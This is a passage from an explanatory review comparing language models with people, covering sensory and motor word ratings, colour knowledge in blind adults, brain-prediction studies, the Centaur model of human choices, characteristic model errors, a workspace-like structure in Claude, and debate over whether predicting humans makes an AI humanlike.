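The language of the question also affected GPT-4's answers. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues in roughly the same way when it answered in Russian. But its colour naming still differed from people's. It chose "turquoise" for 46 of 330 colour samples, while people mostly chose it for only 15.

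### What people leave unsaid

Writers usually skip what their readers already know. Most readers know that ripe bananas are yellow, so writers have more reason to mention a banana's colour when it is green. A learner that counted colour words near "banana" could therefore conclude that bananas are green. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that some smaller language models make this mistake. Larger models mostly avoid it. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls (a kind of salamander), presumably because a large enough collection of text includes almost every such fact.

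Other omissions are harder to repair. Recipe writers tell you to knead the dough for ten minutes, but not how your shoulders lean into it or how the dough pushes back. Few people could describe this well, and readers who have kneaded dough don't need the description. We should therefore expect text to convey bodily movement worst, the senses better, and feelings and opinions best, because people write about them constantly.

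### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested language models on all three. They used two existing collections of human word ratings that share about 4,442 English words. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. The study used seven of these: how good or bad the thing is (valence), how exciting it is, how much control it makes one feel, its size, its association with men or women, how concrete it is, and how easy it is to imagine. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses (touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations inside the body) and through movements of five body parts.

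Four models from 2023 rated the same words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times, with nearly the same instructions that people had received. But when the researchers asked how strongly the model experienced something, it answered that it had no body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The ratings therefore measure how accurately a model describes human experience, and a perfect score wouldn't mean that it has any experience of its own.

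The researchers compared models with people in three ways. First, they computed a rank correlation between the models' and people's average ratings on each scale. Second, they compared single runs of a model with single people, using the agreement between two people as the benchmark. Third, they ran a representational similarity analysis on the ratings in each domain, which compares the distances between words in a model's ratings with those in each person's ratings.

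| Kind of feature | Distances, OpenAI models | Distances, Google models | Cases where a model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 0.36–0.45 | 0.27–0.35 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 0.33–0.45 | 0.01–0.14 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 0.13–0.25 | 0.03–0.14 | 2 of 20 |

Each case in the last column is one model on one scale. All six matches on sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4, which also matched people on all seven other scales.

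The correlations with average ratings show the same contrast. On valence, GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 and GPT-4 0.93. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports median correlations of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the non-sensory, non-motor scales, and 0.35 and 0.57 on the sensory and motor scales.

The decline from feelings to senses to movement is real but differs between model families. In the comparison of distances, the OpenAI models were almost as close to people on sensory features as on non-sensory ones, and were mainly worse on movement. The Google models were worse on the senses but no worse on movement. The overall pattern doesn't seem to come from the choice of words, because it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was.

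Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People describe movements less often than sights or sounds, so there is less text to learn from. Concepts of action may also depend more on having a body, since damage to the brain areas that control movement impairs people's processing of action words. More text about movement should help if the first explanation is right, but it might not if the second is.

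### Whether images made the difference

Because GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, Xu and colleagues checked whether these models improved on the text-only ones mainly where sight matters. They used the human ratings to calculate how closely each of the 18 scales is related to the visual one. Ease of imagining (0.69) and concreteness (0.62) are closely related to it, while taste (0.01) and movement of the torso (0.02) are not. How closely a scale is related to the visual one accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. In the 2023 version, for example, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on the visual scale, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on ease of imagining.

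Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this use of language models as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. It is newer and generally stronger, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained either model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of vision. They also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

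Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Xu and colleagues count the GPT-4 of mid-2023 as a model with visual training, while Hauptman and colleagues describe a version from about the same time as text-only. Marjieh and colleagues also assumed that GPT-4 had trained on images, but found no special benefit for colour. Its correlation with people was higher than the other models' average by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste, and pictures can't have taught it much about pitch. When they showed GPT-4 the colours themselves, it agreed with people slightly less (0.77) than when they gave it only the colours' names (0.79). They attribute GPT-4's higher correlations to richer training on text.

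Visual training doesn't guarantee good ratings either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o mini, which can process images. Its ratings on the visual scale of the Lancaster Norms were essentially uncorrelated with people's (−0.08). The comparison with GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that images contributed to GPT-4's scores, though they may well have.

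*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-only model and a grounded model represent the same concepts with no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters for those concepts. The cleanest comparison would be to train the same network twice on the same text, once with images and once without. None of these studies did that. They also didn't measure values, so they don't show whether training on images would change what a model chooses.

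### Ratings and free associations

A question that asks for a rating already names the feature, so it doesn't test whether a model would produce that feature unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models abstract words and asked for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. It repeated two experiments that psychologists had run with people, one with 293 nouns and four answers per word, the other with 236 words and five answers per word.

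Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories, which in the first experiment were the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. This gives every word a profile, such as half verbal, a quarter emotional and a quarter social. For each category, the researchers correlated a model's share of answers with people's across all the words, and then averaged the four correlations. To score well, a model must therefore give emotional answers for the same words as people do, not just the same number of them overall.

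| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers, 293 nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Free answers, 236 words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people. A language model sorted the answers, but that doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

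The last row of the table comes from a third experiment, in which the same 21 models rated how much they related a word to things like colour, emotion or morality. Here the best model came fairly close to the human ceiling, and larger models did better.

Someone who hears "justice" may remember being cheated and how angry it made them. A model asked to rate how emotional the word is can draw on everything people have written about anger at injustice. But when the model is asked only what comes to mind, it has to choose from everything it has learned about justice, and the words that most often appear nearby are "law", "court" and "fairness". This would explain why emotion is among the models' strengths in Xu and colleagues' ratings but is missing from the models' free answers. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features (patterns of activity) in the Gemma models that track categories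 such as the senses and social matters. Strengthening one of these features made the model give more answers of that kind, so the model contains the information even if it rarely uses it unprompted.

A score of 0.37 is only an indirect measure of how alike the concepts are, because it also reflects habits of answering. Post-training probably affects these habits, since developers train assistants to give clear and informative answers. A person who answered the same question in the style of an encyclopaedia might also score poorly.

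Training on images might not help models much with abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues in which visual training brought models closer to people on pairs of concrete words but helped little with abstract ones.

Ratings have a weakness too, because a little training can change them a lot. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on human sensory and motor ratings of English words and tested it on a separate set. The correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the score for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the senses helped much less.

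The model didn't gain a sense of smell from fine-tuning. Either it already had much of the information and learned to express it as a number, or it learned the habits of the people who do such ratings. In both cases, a low score before fine-tuning is only weak evidence that text lacks the information.

### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind also have to learn about colour without seeing it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 of them with two groups of sighted people. The blind participants largely agreed with the sighted ones about animals' shape, skin texture and size, but much less about colour. This is surprising if they learned mainly from descriptions, because colour is easier to describe in a word than shape.

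Kim, Elli and Bedny suggest that blind people infer much of what they know about how animals look. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can work out that it has feathers, but not that it is pink. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that the contexts in which words are used could be another source of this knowledge.

Later studies support the view that blind people can infer facts about colour when those facts have a reason behind them. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that sighted and blind adults both think two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, which anyone who knows what a stop sign is for could infer. Blind people are less likely to know arbitrary colour facts. In earlier work that Hauptman and colleagues cite,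 all sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did.

Hauptman and colleagues then asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book, benefit from being colourful, and the other half, such as an instruction manual, don't. Individual sighted people's estimates correlated at 0.72 with the average of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. Blind and sighted people both gave higher numbers for objects that benefit from colour. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

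GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with both blind and sighted people's estimates. For differences within matched pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book has than the manual, its estimates correlated with blind people's (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23). We would expect this if language conveys the purposes of colour better than its details. GPT-4 also explained its answer about manuals by referring to those "I've seen", so its explanations may come from how people talk rather than from how it reached the number.

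Other evidence suggests that blind people learn some of what they know from patterns in language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. In *Embodied language of emotions*, participants linked emotions to parts of the body, and the researchers compared their answers with the statistics of Italian text. The correlation was 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people. Still, all groups' answers resembled each other (correlations above 0.79) far more closely than the text statistics.

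This makes it hard to argue that a language model can't know about a sense simply because it lacks that sense. Models may still learn differently from blind people, who have touch, hearing, a body and the chance to ask questions, and who learn from far less language. Large models know more of the arbitrary facts because they have read them stated so many times. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons from an object's purpose or mostly draws on its much larger memory. For some objects, such as scrapbooking tape, its estimates were unlike those of either group.

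## How closely models match human brains and human behaviour

Researchers can compare the answers people and models give in word ratings and free associations. They can also use brain scans to roughly compare what happens before an answer, and psychology experiments to compare long series of choices.

### Fitting a model to a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes over several seconds when nerve cells are active. Each image gives one number for every small cube of brain tissue, or voxel. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses two well-known sets of recordings. In one, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel at two words a second while the scanner took an image every two seconds. This gave 1,211 images per person, or about 40 minutes. In the other, six people read 11 stories from a radio programme. These are among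 the public collections with the most data per person, so a typical study measures a few brains in detail but provides little evidence about how brains differ.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, review 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which use the same basic method. The language model processes the text that the people read, and the researchers record its representations at one layer. They pair each brain image with the representations of words from the preceding seconds, because blood flow lags behind the nerve cells. On one part of the recording, they then fit a linear formula for each voxel:

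ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the values in the representation, w₁ to w_d are the fitted weights, and ŷ is the predicted response. Researchers usually penalise large weights, because a formula with thousands of weights and only about a thousand images could otherwise fit pure noise. They then predict the rest of the recording and correlate the predictions with the measured responses to get the brain score. Many studies divide this score by the noise ceiling, so a correlation of 0.15 with a ceiling of 0.30 gives a normalised score of 0.5.

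The fitting step makes this a lenient test, as it did when He, Trott and Khosla predicted vision models from language models. A high score means the representation contains information about the voxel's response in a form that is easy to read out, but the brain may organise that information quite differently.

### What raises the score

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported in *The neural architecture of language* that, in one set of brain recordings of people reading sentences, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the data. Much of the later research is on which model properties improve these predictions.

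Model size helps, but less clearly than it first seemed. López-Cardona and colleagues cite work by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth in which scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. But larger models also have wider representations, which give the linear formula more values to work with. When Lin, Zhu and Schuler compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and counted only what training added, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Gröger and colleagues' objection to CKA, that wider representations score higher for reasons unrelated to meaning, seems to apply to comparisons with brains too.

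Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in nine years, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting text did not improve the match. This suggests that a model can learn whatever brain scores measure from about as much language as a child hears.

Studies of how the type of training affects a model's match to the brain have had mixed results. Models fine-tuned to summarise stories matched the brain better, although they were no better at predicting text. Multilingual models also matched it better than monolingual ones. In a study of 25 models, training to follow instructions raised the brain-match score by 6% on average, but another study found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Meek and colleagues found that neither fine-tuning on moral reasoning nor fine-tuning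 directly on brain recordings from a study of moral judgement consistently improved the match.

The match usually peaks in the middle layers of the network, after those that mostly encode the words themselves and before those that prepare the next token. The exact position varies, from fairly early in the LLaMA models to about three-quarters of the way through the OPT models.

In most of the studies, training on several modalities helps models predict brain activity, though not in every brain area. Small and colleagues found that combined representations predicted language and social areas better than single-modality ones did, but not visual areas. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), Ryskina and colleagues looked for voxels that respond consistently to a concept whether people read about it or see it. Both text-only models and models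 with vision predicted these voxels well.

Text can partly predict how people's brains respond to pictures. *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) uses brain recordings from eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. The language model received only captions, but its representations predicted responses in high-level visual areas, and whole captions worked better than their individual words. This fits the coarse match between text and images described earlier. A caption and the activity in a visual area can both reflect that a scene shows people eating outdoors, even if they have little else in common.

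López-Cardona and colleagues read the 25 studies as general support for the Platonic hypothesis, though they note that the studies differ too much in data and methods to allow more than qualitative conclusions. The support is weaker than it looks, because a linear formula can miss the kind of fine disagreement that Koepke and colleagues found between text and images.

### How much simple features explain

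In *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings behind Schrimpf's result. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into fitting and testing sets, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Brain signals drift slowly, so the response to a sentence resembles the response to the previous one, regardless of their meaning. A feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the responses better than the language models did.

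The researchers then kept neighbouring sentences together and tested other simple features. Untrained language models had scored surprisingly well in earlier work, but here they explained nothing that a sentence's length and its position in the passage didn't already explain. For trained models, these two features and a list of numbers for each word that stayed the same in every context accounted for most of the score. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

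Studies of other recordings have found that some of the match survives such controls. In the Harry Potter data, Merlin and Toneva removed what information about individual words and success at next-word prediction could explain, and some of the match in language areas remained. Oota, Gupta and Toneva found that specific linguistic properties contributed to the match in recordings of people listening to stories. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the correlations depend on training on human language, so they can't be an effect of architecture or recording drift.

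Tuckute and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. They fitted a formula to brain responses to 1,000 sentences, used it to pick new sentences that should increase or reduce activity in the language areas, and showed these to new people. The areas responded as predicted. A feature that only tracked time in the scanner could not have predicted these responses.

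The match between language models and human brains is real, but it seems to depend mainly on what the words mean. Kauf and colleagues likewise concluded in 2023 that word content contributes more to the match than syntax does. Representing who and what a sentence is about would account for much of a model's score, and two very different systems could both do that. Two papers from May 2026 have titles that point the same way. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* has the subtitle "Prediction Scores Are Not Enough", and *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* accepts the match but questions the usual explanations of it.

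### Centaur and ten million human choices

Psychologists often model behaviour with a small formula made for one task. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a person keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays and corrects it after every reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far a single result moves the estimate. With α = 0.5, a reward of 1 moves an estimate of 0.5 to 0.75. The model then assigns a higher probability to choosing the machine with the higher estimate. The model is a specific hypothesis about what goes on in a person's head, and it may be wrong.

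In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to model human behaviour in 160 experiments with one language model. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks including gambling, memory, categorisation and planning. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this dataset and named the result Centaur. They kept the original model's weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss, so Centaur did not learn to write instructions.

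The researchers tested the model on the 10% of participants they had held back and on experiments outside the training data. The table gives the average loss on people's actual choices (lower is better).

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Planning task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
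| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist formulas. Centaur beat these formulas in all but one experiment. Llama's result is better evidence about ordinary pretraining, because Llama was not trained on the experiments. It still came close to the formulas psychologists had designed for them, though it had the advantage of seeing each participant's earlier choices.

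The logical reasoning items came from a law school admission test, whose questions normally have five options. Random guessing among five options would give a loss of 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur did better than Llama in a new domain but no better than chance.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal representations with brain scans. In scans of 94 people making 300 choices each, these representations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did at every layer tested. In scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, the gain in correlation over Llama was only 0.007 and barely significant. Training on choices therefore seems to have brought the model closer to brain activity during choosing, but hardly at all during reading.

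### What Centaur's critics found

Researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur needs information about a task to predict people's choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), they removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it matched people best. Centaur still beat the specialist formulas on all four. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the formulas on two. People's choices form patterns, such as long runs of the same button, and a model can exploit these without information about what the buttons do.

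In another condition, the instructions told the model to answer J every time, but Centaur kept predicting the participants' choices. The Zhejiang researchers take this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions, but this test is less fair than the others because the transcript also showed a participant who was not pressing J every time. A good predictor of that participant should ignore the instruction too. Still, Centaur did significantly better with the original text in all conditions, so it uses some of what the text conveys about the task.

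A more serious problem appears when Centaur has to act without a human record to follow. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A formula that predicts "same as last time" correctly predicts most of a person's choices, because people rarely change machines. But when the formula plays on its own, it stays with the same machine long after the swap.

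Centaur showed a similar weakness. It predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap and in some runs pressed one button for the whole session. Llama adapted more appropriately. The comparison data for this task came from a Rescorla–Wagner formula, not from people. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, where participants must notice that a hidden rule has changed, Centaur made far more errors than people do. It both kept using the old rule and failed to stick with the right one.

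Binz and colleagues had also run tests of this kind, with better results. On another slot-machine task, Centaur's average score was similar to people's (54.1 for Centaur, 52.8 for people), and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce the task's best-known effect, which is that people explore more when they have more rounds left. The two findings are compatible because a player can score about as well as people do without adjusting its exploration to the number of rounds left.

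Other critics dispute that a model must think like people because it predicts their behaviour. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from those of people. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks basic limits of the human mind, and that even a perfect match would explain nothing. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", and adds that the published paper had already toned down an earlier claim that Centaur was the first unified model of human cognition.

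The Nature paper partly answers the objection about explanation. In an experiment on choosing between products, another language model proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties with the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted people's choices much better than this rule did. In the cases where only Centaur was right, the researchers saw that people sometimes sided with a reliable expert against the majority. A formula that combined the two considerations then predicted choices as well as Centaur. Researchers can use Centaur in this way to estimate how much of the behaviour is predictable, but they still have to find the explanation themselves.

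### Errors that people rarely make

In 2024, leading chatbots often said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or that "strawberry" contains two r's. They also made mistakes on altered riddles. In one riddle's original version, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When the question was changed to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, models often still answered "the mother".

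The usual explanation for the spelling error is tokens. A model receives "strawberry" as two or three units that don't show their letters, so it has to have learned the spelling from text. This makes counting characters harder, but a capable model can learn to do it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the chatbot model Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly stated how many characters a line of text had for nearly all of 11 passages. It could also break lines at about the right width without being asked for a number.

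Some causal evidence links mistakes in comparing decimals to the training text. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce examined a small Llama model that gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8, and found internal activity related to Bible verses and dates. In a Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:8. When Transluce switched off the units related to verses, the model answered correctly more often. This shows one cause in one small model, and other models may get the comparison wrong for different reasons.

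Altered riddles fit a broader pattern described in *Embers of Autoregression*. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same. A model trained to predict text tends to give familiar answers even when the question rules them out. People do this too, if less drastically. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.

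The famous examples are a poor test of which of these errors persist in the models of 2026. People have discussed the strawberry question online so often that a model may have read the answer, so a fair test needs unfamiliar words and new riddles. Models that reason in writing before they answer can also spell out a word or line up two decimals, which may prevent the error without removing its cause. The evidence above suggests that tokens and training text contribute to these errors, but none of it isolates the effect of the architecture.

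### A workspace inside a language model

Models that make different errors from humans could still have a similar overall organisation. Global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious access in neuroscience, describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. We can then report it, deliberately hold it in mind and reason with it, but the workspace can hold only a little at a time.

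Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, looked for something with the same functions in Claude models. For each word, they computed a direction that makes the model more likely to output that word, the same kind of direction that Murphy and Brostow rotated from one model to another. Usually only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of these directions the J-space.

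By design, these directions are related to what a model can output. Surprisingly, they also carry steps of reasoning that the model doesn't output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

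Different processes in the model can use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match China. But across 16 types of question, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the method fails to find the directions it uses for them.

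The closest parallel with people is the split between deliberate and automatic processing. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, much as a person can speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. The information that the text was Spanish must therefore also have been available elsewhere in the model.

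Suppressing the ten most active directions at each position had similarly selective effects. The model could still classify sentiment and judge grammaticality, but at the strongest setting it found it nearly impossible to answer questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

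The J-space is also small, accounting for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were active at any point. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them became active after the first few, including many it had not yet read. This looks more like having a topic in mind than remembering a list. When the model was told to ignore something, it activated that thing more than when nobody had mentioned it, just as people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more.

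Although the workspaces function similarly in these ways, their architectures differ. According to the theory, information in the brain circulates in loops, and processors compete to place it in the workspace. A language model passes information through its layers once for each token and has no clearly separate processors for different inputs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these differences, but they found one possible counterpart to the brain's sudden commitment to a single interpretation. When they blended the input for two country names, the early layers reflected the mixture in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activity settled on one country or the other.

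Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers on the original paper, which was still being revised, partly in response to their queries. Their comments are useful scrutiny but not a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings do not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

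It is also unclear whether human text helps produce this organisation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the organisation arises because a shared format lets a network write an intermediate result once and use it in many places. That might benefit any system that has to combine many skills, whatever it learned from. Human text could still matter, since the directions correspond to words and the model learned its words from people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to look for the same structure in networks trained on something other than language.

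## Whether predicting people makes a system like them

Brain scans and psychology experiments can show how alike people and models are, but not whether the training task caused the likeness. Some writers therefore argue from the task itself about whether to expect a system to end up like people if it learns to predict what they write.

### The actress in the bar

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She learns to predict each person individually, just as a language model uses everything earlier in a text to predict that particular writer's next word. They argue that this wouldn't make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would work against drunkenness, because being drunk would make her confuse drunk Alice with drunk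 Carol. They say she also wouldn't feel drunk if she later acted out one of her predictions.

A small calculation shows why predicting several people differs from being one of them. The best prediction of the next word is an average over everyone who might be speaking:

p(word | text) = Σ P(speaker | text) · p(word | speaker, text)

Suppose that after "I'll have", Alice says "another" 80% of the time and Carol 10% (the numbers are invented), and that the text so far fits both women equally well. The best prediction is 45%, with an expected loss of 0.69. A predictor that reacted as Alice would have a higher expected loss, 0.99. But once the text makes clear that Alice is speaking, the best prediction is Alice's 80%. We can't tell from the formula whether a system reaches that prediction by working like Alice or in some other way. Chat assistants are mostly in the situation where the speaker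 is clear, because post-training gives them one main character to continue.

The argument has five premises:

1. Pretraining makes a network predict many individuals, which is a different task from being one of them. This follows from the loss, and hardly anyone disputes it.
2. A network that entered the states of the people it predicts would predict them worse. This is an empirical claim. It is convincing for drunkenness, which impairs nearly everything, and less so for kindness or caution.
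3. Training therefore produces machinery that predicts such states without being in them. This follows from premise 2 only if training reliably removes whatever harms prediction, which is also an empirical matter.
4. People predict each other by using their own brain as a template. To guess what an angry friend will do, they let part of themselves get angry. A network has no such template at the start. The claim about people is empirical. The claim about networks is true of their random starting values, but leaves open what they have by the end of training.
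5. When developers turn predictions into behaviour, that behaviour doesn't reveal what steers the system. This is empirical too, and the hardest to test.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we shouldn't expect a machine to have a human-like mental state by default, though they don't claim it's impossible. They apply this even to a model trained only on people's kind utterances. They write that such a model might move them to tears, but "it wouldn't be real". As far as they knew, nobody had tried training one by late 2024.

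Premise 2 fails for some skills, because predicting the result of a calculation can require doing the calculation. In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimist Simplicia asks the pessimist Doomimir why his actress analogy doesn't also imply that networks can't do arithmetic. Her example is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small transformers trained to predict the answers to such problems, with a prime number in place of 12, put the numbers on a circle and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock, nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150, and their sum is a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

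Doomimir replies that arithmetic consists only of knowledge, whereas drunkenness also involves impaired judgement, which would make a predictor worse. That seems right about drunkenness, but it doesn't settle whether kindness is more like drunkenness or arithmetic. Simplicia adds that for safety, it would be enough for the system to reliably compute kind behaviour, whatever it was like inside.

### Nature and nurture

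Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, defends the opposite view, arguing that for a sufficiently capable AI system, training matters more than the hardware, the learning rule or the network design. Viteri expects most alignment researchers to predict an alien mind even if developers could give the system the equivalent of a human childhood, with a loving family and peers to get along with.

One reason to expect a system that predicts people to resemble them is that few kinds of mind work well. The most capable AI systems share nearly the same architecture, and accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal features, such as curve detectors. Simplicia gives a similar example from language, using word2vec and FastText, two programs that represent words as lists of numbers. They differ in code and training data, but their results look very similar when each word is described by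 its closeness to a shared set of reference words.

Viteri extends this argument to values, because values are built out of concepts. For example, a system that tried to maximise the number of paperclips would need the concept of a paperclip. If usefulness determines which concepts a system forms, it might also determine which of those concepts the system pursues. Viteri expects that octopuses who invented transformers would have reasonably human values, because they would first have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade, which require cooperation on a huge scale.

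A third reason is the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that learn from scratch with lots of computing power beat those that rely on built-in knowledge. Viteri notes that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about ancient Rome than studying the model's weights.

The Rome example is good evidence of a model's knowledge, but not of what it would choose. The octopus example even fits poorly with the essay's title, since the octopuses share neither our brains nor our data and end up like us because they had to cooperate. A model that has only predicted text has never had to cooperate, so it could only pick up the results second-hand, from people who have. Viteri also admits that a civilisation of paperclip makers might cooperate very well, and leaves the link between cooperation and human values for a later argument. The conclusion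 is not especially reassuring either, because Viteri thinks that large base models do look alien and expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, so the wisdom could come too late for us.

Another difficulty is that children contribute a lot to their own upbringing. Most children play with others because they want to. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no full language to learn from developed a sign language with its own grammar. A chess program placed in a loving home would only get better at chess. What a child learns from its surroundings depends on its drives, so copying the surroundings isn't enough.

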